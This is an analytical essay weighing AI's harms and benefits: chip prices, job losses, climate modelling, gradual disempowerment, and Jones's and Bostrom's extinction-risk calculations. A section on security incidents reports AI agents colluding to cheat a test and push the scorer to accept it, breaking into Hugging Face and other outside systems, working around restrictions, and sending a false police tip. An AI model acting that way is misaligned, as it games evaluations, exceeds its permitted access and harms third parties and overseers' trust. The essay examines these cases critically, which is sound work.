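AI's role is easier to trace in the market for memory chips, which data centres, phones and PCs all need. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) reports, using figures from the market researcher IDC, that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. New factories take years to build, so in the meantime phone makers must outbid other buyers or make fewer phones. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%.

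The 29% is a rise in the average price, not in the price of every phone. The average also rises when manufacturers stop making cheap models. Suppose they sell 40 phones at $150 and 60 at $500, for an average of $360. If they sell 14 fewer cheap phones and change no prices, the average rises to $394, or nearly 10%. In this invented example, that is about a third of a 29% rise.

Cheap phones are disappearing fast. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Some of these models will still be sold, but for more than $200, and many buyers will have to keep an old phone or go without. These buyers are likely to be poorer than the people who benefit most from AI.

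Economists would point out that a higher price is partly a transfer from buyers to chip makers. The loss to society comes from the phones that are never made, and it has to be weighed against the value of what the chips do in data centres. If AI companies can pay more for memory because their customers value the results more, the total effect could be positive even though phone buyers lose.

The shortage should also shrink in time, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to build factories. But if demand for AI grows as fast as the new supply, prices could stay high for years. IDC expects shipments to fall again in 2027. So this is a clear case of an unintended harm, but a weak argument against AI as a whole unless the shortage lasts. (Phone buyers are not the only outsiders who pay for data centres, which also add to carbon emissions.)

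### The missing white-collar jobs

Job losses are potentially a much larger harm, but it is harder to tell how many AI has caused. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, compared white-collar employment with the level it would have reached if its 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million expected on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

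The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. No list of these workers exists, so the estimate depends entirely on how many jobs there would have been without AI. The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, because interest rates rose and companies were reversing their huge pandemic-era hiring. The Burning Glass Institute is less cautious in the report's subtitle, which begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

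The figure depends on the assumed trend. The whole gap would disappear if, for reasons unrelated to AI, white-collar employment would have grown about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than that trend after 2019. The timing also suggests other causes for at least the early part of the decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and coding agents that impressed experienced programmers were more than two years away.

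Comparing workers within the same firms gives better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The estimate allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, so it does not attribute to AI a cut that high interest rates cause equally across a company's hiring. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work rather than assisting with it, and it remained with technology firms excluded. Interest rates could still explain some of it if they lead firms to cut the same junior jobs that AI affects.

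An August 2026 update found that these young workers still lagged behind, largely because of weaker hiring, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The update presented its findings as descriptive, not causal. In June, Yale's Budget Lab had found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment. Both findings can be true because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a large change for them may hardly affect the total.

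### Call centres

Companies introduced chatbots early in customer service, so call centres should be among the first places where AI reduces employment. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009.

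The spread of AI chatbots at the same time proves little by itself, but Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two grew together before ChatGPT appeared. Afterwards, call centre employment stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing. A general slump would have affected both, so the cause is probably specific to call centres, and AI is the most obvious candidate.

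The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, seems to be an exception. Its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 3.7%, and employed 1.68 million, according to national industry association figures reported by The Straits Times. The association has lowered its 2028 target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, but the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year and may just have been too ambitious.

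These figures don't refute Revelio Labs' finding, because they cover one country and include firms that do more than answer calls. The global decline began in rich countries, and some of the work lost there may have moved to the Philippines. AI may encourage this. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI helps with language. The Philippine figures also don't rule out job losses from AI there, since hiring might have been stronger without it. AI's effect will be harder to isolate in later comparisons, because US lawmakers and regulators are considering measures to bring call centres back to the US, and clients may already be postponing expansion abroad.

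A 2025 study helps explain why AI can raise or lower employment. It found that AI assistance increased the number of issues customer support workers resolved per hour by 15%. If the number of issues stays the same, a firm then needs 13% fewer workers (1 − 1/1.15). If lower costs attract 15% more work, it needs as many workers as before, and if they attract more than that, it has to hire.

In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, few call-centre workers moved to better jobs, contrary to the usual reply to worries about job losses. Only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, proposes that governments use revenue from AI's productivity gains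 to create jobs in care, education and public services. Whether they will is a political question, and the possibility of a remedy doesn't reduce the harm to workers in the meantime.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

Unwanted actions have done much less damage so far, but they attract the most attention from people who worry about future AI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then worked together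 for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

OpenAI later discussed the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, and paused some of its training for two weeks in August. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last.

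Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that several of the company's models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected. The company notified everyone affected.

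In October, Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

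### Whether the incidents were only accidents

The three common replies all apply here: the damage was small, companies can disconnect their tests from the internet, and human error arguably caused the earlier Anthropic cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames human error and denies that any model decided to break out. Anthropic adds that each case involved a single copy of Claude, which stuck to its assigned exercise and never concealed evidence. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

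Human error explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why they attacked them. Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This result is the strongest reason to look for a cause in the models as well as in the test environments. Human error is an even weaker explanation for Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents cooperated over several days, and for the October cases in which Claude got around a restriction.

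These reports can't establish how common such behaviour is. Four models in 481 million transcripts is not a useful rate, because in most of those transcripts Claude presumably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anything. A better measure would count only the occasions when it had both. The reports also depend on what companies choose to look for and publish. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents with deep access to the company's records. METR wants them to ask whether agents deceived people, whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

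### When present harms are evidence about later AI

A harm from today's AI is evidence about more capable systems if its cause will persist and matter at least as much. Harms caused by incompetence, such as the useless egg order by the AI café manager in Stockholm, do not meet this condition because more capable systems will probably not repeat them.

Harms that result from AI being useful are more likely to grow as it improves. If people are lonelier because they ask AI for help instead of each other, an AI that can help with more things will replace more of those conversations. Losses of junior office jobs are also likely to grow, unless better AI creates enough new work for beginners. Phone prices depend more on how many chips AI needs and how quickly manufacturers can supply them than on how capable AI is, so the present shortage is a poor guide to prices in 2040.

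The security incidents lie somewhere in between. A badly configured test is a human mistake that companies can learn from, though the same mistake would be more dangerous with a more capable model. A model that competently pursues an aim its operators did not want becomes more effective at it as its abilities grow. Models from two companies did this, which suggests that the problem is not confined to one company's training. Training could also remove the behaviour, which is why METR's question about particular training runs matters. If investigators could trace the behaviour to one kind of training and developers stopped using it, the July break-in would be weak evidence about later models. It would be much stronger evidence if the behaviour came back under different training. Even then, an argument that connects a break-in at one company to an existential catastrophe would need further premises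 about what later systems could do and whether anyone could stop them.

The same test applies to reassuring evidence. Philippine call centres grew in 2025, when AI could help with a customer's problem but a person often had to resolve it. Their growth then gives little reason to expect growth once AI can resolve the problem alone.

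## Projected side effects on climate and on human influence

Records of deployed AI cover only harms that have already happened and that somebody could link to AI. Nobody can trace a flood to the electricity one data centre used, because the carbon dioxide from generating it mixes with all other emissions and warms the planet for centuries. If people lost influence over companies and governments, that harm would also build up slowly across a whole society, and most of it would still be in the future. Claims about such harms have to rest on a model or a chain of reasoning, so their reliability depends on the assumptions behind them.

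### AI in a model of the climate and the economy

An integrated assessment model combines a model of the economy with a model of the climate. Production emits carbon dioxide, which raises the temperature, and the higher temperature reduces production. The best-known such model is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed. In its 2023 version, warming of T degrees Celsius above the preindustrial level reduces world output by 0.3467% × T², so 3°C of warming reduces it by 3.1% and 4.5°C by 7.0%.

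Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE through four channels:

| Channel | Effect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Building and running data centres causes emissions | 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 |
| Growth | A larger, more automated economy uses more energy | Depends on the growth scenario |
| Savings | AI helps other industries emit less, for example by managing power grids better | At most 10% of emissions |
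| Adaptation | AI reduces the damage from warming, for example through better flood forecasts | At most 42% of the damage, and half of that by 2050 |

With adaptation at its assumed 2050 level, 3°C of warming would cost about 2.5% of output instead of 3.1%.

Ye and colleagues ran the model with two growth scenarios. In the first, AI resembles ordinary information technology and adds only half of Acemoglu's central estimate to productivity by 2030. Growth in income per person then settles at about 2.1% a year, whereas in DICE without this boost it declines to 1.8% by 2100. In the second, AI sets off a new industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100, a figure they chose because past industrial revolutions had multiplied growth by 2.1 to 2.5. That is still far below the 30% a year associated with explosive growth, so the model is of little use for studying that case.

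The main results assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, to about $43 in 2100.

| Result | DICE without the AI boost | Ordinary technology | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Gain from AI | – | 7.6% | 87.2% |
| Climate cost | – | 1.6% | 23.2% |
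| Share of the gain lost | – | 21% | 27% |
| Share lost with the best carbon tax | – | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Share lost with a 2°C limit | – | 10.6% | 3.0% |

The gains and costs are permanent changes in consumption. A cost of 1.6% is as bad as everyone consuming 1.6% less for ever.

AI worsens climate change in both scenarios but still leaves the world better off, by about 6% and 64% after accounting for its effect on the climate. The study therefore supports a side-effect claim, but it is only weak evidence against the net-value claim because it leaves out inequality, unemployment and the chance of an existential catastrophe. It also treats the world as one household, so extra income for a shareholder in California can make up for a lost harvest in Bangladesh.

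### The assumptions behind the climate cost

The result depends most on how warming damages the economy. In DICE, warming lowers the level of output. Some studies suggest that it slows growth instead, so Ye and colleagues also tested a version in which 3°C of warming cuts annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points. After 50 years at that temperature, output would be about 26% lower than without the warming. If AI is an ordinary technology and climate policy stays weak, the climate cost in this version is 106% of the gain from AI. This is the only combination they tested in which AI leaves the world worse off. With milder damage, the cost is 5% of the gain.

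The method also seems to count some of the effects of weak climate policy as costs of AI. It measures the cost against an ideal world in which AI raises output but the temperature follows a path from DICE, apparently the one under the best climate policy, in which warming reaches 2.6°C. With weak policy and no AI boost, warming in DICE already reaches 3.4°C, so AI causes only 0.1°C of the 0.9°C gap between the ordinary-technology scenario and the ideal. The climate costs said to offset a fifth of AI's gains are probably better read as the combined costs of AI and weak policy.

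The figure for computing is doubtful too. The 220 million tonnes come from estimates for data centres in general, and much of their work in 2020 had nothing to do with AI. Ye and colleagues divide this figure by the value of AI capital alone, which probably overstates AI's emissions per dollar. They also assume that the AI sector decarbonises no faster than the rest of the economy after 2050. In the industrial-revolution scenario, computing adds 40.4 billion tonnes in 2100, more than 180 times the starting figure.

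A rough check is to remove computing emissions and keep everything else the same. Emissions in 2100 would then be about 67 billion tonnes in the ordinary-technology scenario and 75 billion in the industrial revolution scenario. Both are above the 62 billion in DICE, so AI would still add to emissions, though by less.

### Estimates that AI could cut emissions

Data centres are using more electricity. According to estimates that Ye and colleagues collected, those in the United States used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put global use at 269 terawatt-hours in 2020 and expects between 669 and 1,246 in 2030. Estimates of data centres' emissions around 2020 range from 38 to 330 million tonnes, partly because only some include emissions from manufacturing the equipment.

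The emissions AI might save are considerably larger. The IEA thinks AI could save 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, even without major breakthroughs. The economist Nicholas Stern and his colleagues estimate 3.2 to 5.4 billion, or 14 to 24% of emissions in the sectors they studied. Ye and colleagues assume 3 billion. Some researchers compare these savings with the emissions of data centres and conclude that AI will reduce emissions overall.

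The disagreement is mostly about what to count. The optimistic estimates leave out the extra emissions from a larger economy. They also describe how much AI could reduce emissions if people used it to do so, but a company can also use AI to find more oil. In Ye and colleagues' model, AI would have to cut emissions per unit of output by about 28% to cancel out its other effects if it is an ordinary technology, and by 90% if it brings an industrial revolution. Even if Stern's highest figure applied to the whole economy, it would fall short.

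Still, the 10% ceiling on savings looks too strict for the industrial-revolution scenario. AI that more than doubled the growth rate would presumably also speed up research on batteries, reactors and carbon capture. In the model, AI raises general productivity but can improve clean energy only slightly.

Climate policy would also remove most of the harm without requiring less AI. With a 2°C limit, the best level of AI investment in 2100 rises from 3.3% to 3.7% of output in the ordinary-technology scenario and from 5.1% to 12.7% in the industrial-revolution scenario, because a less damaged economy makes AI more profitable.

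### Losing influence without a revolt by AI

The usual story about losing control to AI involves a system that disobeys. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no system ever did. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought.
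3. As AI replaces that work and thought, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to insist.
4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI will help them do it more effectively.
5. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence events, and perhaps cannot even keep themselves alive.

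In the economy, people who earn no wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. In culture, a way of life that ruins its followers has tended to die out, because only people could carry it on. AI could keep producing and spreading the ideas behind such a way of life, whatever happened to the people who believed them.

The state depends on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A general strike today stops trains and closes hospitals, and a government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. If AI ran the trains and the army, and taxes on AI companies paid for both, the government could ignore strikes and protests. People might still have the vote, but a government that broke its promises would have less to fear between elections.

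These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of the country's income can lobby for looser rules, and AI-made news and entertainment can persuade people that handing over more decisions is sensible. Competition also pushes companies to hand over decisions, because a company that has people check every one will be slower than its rivals. Countries face similar pressure not to regulate, because a country that restricts AI may fall behind others.

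*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies this reasoning to government. Human deliberation looks slow, so officials delegate more to AI. They lose practice at making decisions and eventually cannot challenge AI's decisions, although they keep their formal authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, suggests an earlier stage in which people compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If the AI distorts what those teams value but the teams outperform people working without it, important work may drift away from what people want even at this earlier stage.

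### The historical evidence

Kulveit and colleagues use history to support the link between usefulness and influence. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who needed money and soldiers for their wars had to bargain with their subjects, who gained rights in return. Rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources, need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

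This is decent evidence that governments treat people better when they need them. But the pattern has exceptions. Norway, for example, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. That suggests institutions built while people are needed can outlast the need, at least for some decades. Even an oil state needs some of its people to work and fight, so no historical case shows what a government does when it needs nobody.

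Kulveit and colleagues cite another precedent, from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, against the idea that owning capital will protect people. Britain's landed aristocrats owned the country's most valuable asset before the industrial revolution, but industrialists still overtook them. However, the aristocrats lost their dominance to other people, and many stayed rich.

### Ownership, votes and loyal AI

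The most common objection nevertheless concerns ownership. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report on explosive growth, argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that if people stop earning wages and AI systems own nothing, all income will go to the human owners of capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that those wages would fall to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax what was left. Davidson does expect power to become concentrated among a few people, which is a serious harm but a different one from the harm Kulveit and colleagues describe.

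Current ownership figures support his view on concentration. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, report that the Gini coefficient for the United States, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. They recommend giving everyone a stake in capital or a basic income funded by taxes on capital. They also observe that, for people who own nothing, it makes no difference whether the profits go to foreigners or to autonomous AI.

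Such policies would address much of the economic worry, but only if the state still acted on behalf of people whose work it no longer needed, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Property also depends on the state, because a share certificate is worth something only while a state enforces it. The timing of redistribution may therefore matter as much as its design, since voters who still work and pay taxes are in a better position to demand a share of capital than voters who do neither.

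Elections and the law are another possible safeguard. In an online discussion, *Gradual disempowerment*, one reader asks what would stop a politician from winning on a promise to end an obviously bad situation, and how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The reader wants a simple scenario in which every step is plausible and AI, rather than a dictator or a rich elite, ends up in control. One author of the paper under discussion doesn't give such a scenario, but replies that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the reader's assumptions failing completely, and expects the assumption about AI rights to weaken first.

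Defenders of the argument also point out that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. But British monarchs noticed that they were losing power, and some fought to keep it. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was deposed. If the analogy holds, the people who stand to lose power to AI will resist.

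Davidson relies most on AI staying loyal and truthful to its users. Heads of government and of AI companies could ask it where events were leading, and they are few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to a loyal and more competent AI could give people more control over what happens to them, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

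Much depends on whom the AI is loyal to. An AI that faithfully serves a tax office may not serve the taxpayer or the minister. People may also prefer not to hear warnings. Davidson himself describes a world in which customers choose AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, companies sell what customers choose, and people who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. He finds this scenario more convincing than he expected.

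Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also produce feedback that counters harm, such as strikes, new parties and popular movements, and he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before the AI arrives. This objection seems right about the early stages, when workers who lose their jobs can still vote, organise and withhold other work. It is weaker for later stages if AI has by then taken away the means of resistance.

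The objections make it hard to see how AI would weaken the bargaining power of the people who own and command it, though they don't refute the claim that it weakens most people's. On present arguments, a world in which a narrow human elite keeps its influence is more plausible than one in which nobody has any.

### Observations that would test the projections

The two projections have different weaknesses. Anyone who doubts a number in the climate assessment can change it and recalculate the result. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but do not measure how fast it works or how strong the opposing forces are, so their argument does not establish whether disempowerment would take 20 years or 200, or whether it would happen at all. Permanence is especially hard to show because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it requires people to lose both their influence and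 every realistic means of regaining it.

Temperature measurements can't test the climate projection soon, because a change of 0.1°C by 2100 is no larger than ordinary year-to-year variation. The projection's assumptions are easier to check. To measure disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. These would show how much people delegate, but a company can delegate a great deal and still do what its owners want. Observing what happens when people try to reverse a decision would be more informative.

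| Projection | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds to warming | Data centres run mainly on new gas and coal plants; emissions rise with AI-driven growth | AI saves several billion tonnes a year by 2035, and total emissions fall while growth speeds up |
| The climate cost exceeds AI's gains | Better evidence that warming slows growth permanently, while carbon prices stay low and AI adds little to growth | Evidence that warming lowers output only once, or much higher carbon prices |
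| Most people lose influence | Governments that depend less on taxes from wages become less responsive to voters | Voters who do little paid work win and keep a large share of the income from AI |
| All humans lose influence | AI systems gain property rights, or owners and ministers try to change what their AI does and fail | Owners, courts and elected governments regularly overrule AI systems and make the change stick |

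Evidence for the third row could appear years before any evidence for the fourth. A rise in capital's share of income, for example, would fit both Davidson's forecast of a human elite and Kulveit and colleagues' forecast of general disempowerment. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find out whether the richest owners still get what they want from the companies that AI runs for them.

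## Calculations of whether the benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe

AI that warmed the planet and left most people without influence could still be worth having if it also cured most diseases. To weigh such benefits against the side effects and the chance of catastrophe, a critic has to decide whose welfare counts and how much to discount later benefits. The critic also has to choose an alternative for comparison, because AI built today may be better than no AI but worse than AI built more slowly or in 20 years.

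No published calculation seems to include all of this. In the best-known attempts, the economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom weigh faster growth and longer lives against the risk of extinction but leave out most side effects.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, asks how long society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, and each year of use carries a chance δ of extinction. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Society chooses T to maximise

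e^(−δT) · u(c)

Here u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c, on a scale where death counts as zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives g·c·u′(c) = δ·u(c), so society should stop when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c))

The quantity v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is now about 6. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, another year of AI brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6% (1% of 6), so it is worth having. At a risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so society should shut the AI down at once.

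How long to continue depends on how fast v rises as people get richer, which depends on γ, a measure of how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. The table shows Jones's results for growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, with today's consumption set to 1.

| γ | v(c) | Years of use | Consumption rises to | Total chance of extinction |
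|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If γ is 2, for example, v reaches 10 when 7c − 1 = 10, so c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Well-being is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better. If γ is 1, well-being has no ceiling, and society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

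Rich people should also accept less risk than poor people. With γ at 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, and the richer person should accept less than 0.8%.

Jones made up the risk figures to illustrate his model, and he does not say whether society should shut AI down. In his model, two people who agree about the growth and the danger can reach opposite conclusions because they value extra consumption differently.

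### Longer lives and late benefits

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The model gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking:

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
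| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For the two higher values of γ, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite consumption. Extra years of life do not lose value in this model as extra consumption does, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A rough calculation shows that the lower death rate accounts for most of the effect. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and a death rate of 1% brings the total to 2%, so a person's future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 present years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. Without counting the extra consumption, a gamble with that gain breaks even at a 25% risk of losing everything.

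The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medicine, and Jones assumes the medical gains instead of deriving them. Ordinary economic side effects hardly change the calculation. If they reduced growth from 10% to 7.5%, the highest acceptable risk with γ = 2 would fall only from 4.9% to 4.3%. Harms that growth rates don't measure, such as a loss of political influence, could matter more.

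In his 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI, but breaking just one link may be enough to cause harm. An AI that is superhuman at programming but mediocre at everything else would do little for growth, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If weak links held growth to 4%, the highest acceptable risk with γ at 2 would be 2.5%, about half the acceptable risk at 10% growth.

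The record so far fits this order, since AI agents broke into another company's computers in a year when few economists saw much effect on national growth. But attackers face weak links as well. Someone who steals the design of a virus still has to make and spread the virus, and people can guard both steps.

### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities. Critics often compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because 170,000 people already die every day.

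His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without AI. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

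(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Bostrom's 97% figure is the break-even point of a deliberately simple comparison, not a risk he presents as acceptable. He considers only people now alive, leaving future generations for later work, and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It also depends on how much a year of life in the distant future counts compared with next year. With a 3% discount rate, which Bostrom uses in later models, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years, without AI and 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33, with it. The threshold then falls from 97% to 44%. If the medical treatments also arrived 20 years after the launch, because of slow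 steps such as clinical trials, the threshold would be about 21%.

### How long to wait

Few people want to choose between now and never, so most of Bostrom's paper is about delay. Waiting gives safety researchers time, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and P(t) the chance that a launch at time t kills everyone. P starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r. Life expectancy is then

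E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − P(t))/m₁

The first term is the years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive for it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best moment to launch:

P(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the right-hand side is 19%. Society should wait to launch until the risk has fallen to 19%, or launch at once if it is already lower. The waits below come from the same formula.

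| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The wait tends to be shorter when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

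Bostrom then discounts the future at 3% a year, which lengthens the waits, from 9.4 years to 11.3 in the middle case, because distant centuries of life count for less. A better quality of life after the launch shortens them. He also considers that extra years may lose value as a life gets longer. Most people, for example, would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. By an estimate from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. By itself, this lowers the now-or-never threshold only from 97% to 93%, and it makes the waits in the timing model somewhat longer.

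Letting the speed of safety research vary is the change that matters most for policy. Bostrom expects this research to progress at a moderate speed until AGI exists, very fast for some weeks or months once researchers can study the actual system, fast for about another year, and slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test how dangerous the system is, it is best to launch soon if the tests go well and otherwise keep working on safety, rather than fix a date in advance.

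The best launch date also varies by person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects most strongly to the omission of future generations, which is surprising from Bostrom because he argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström regards the statement that Bostrom's paper recommends no policy as a way to avoid responsibility for its message, and fears that politicians and company leaders will take the numbers literally.

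When critics raised the same point in an online discussion, Bostrom answered that, all things considered, he would not endorse the narrow view. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethical position, and that philosophers learn something by working out one part at a time. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. The critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

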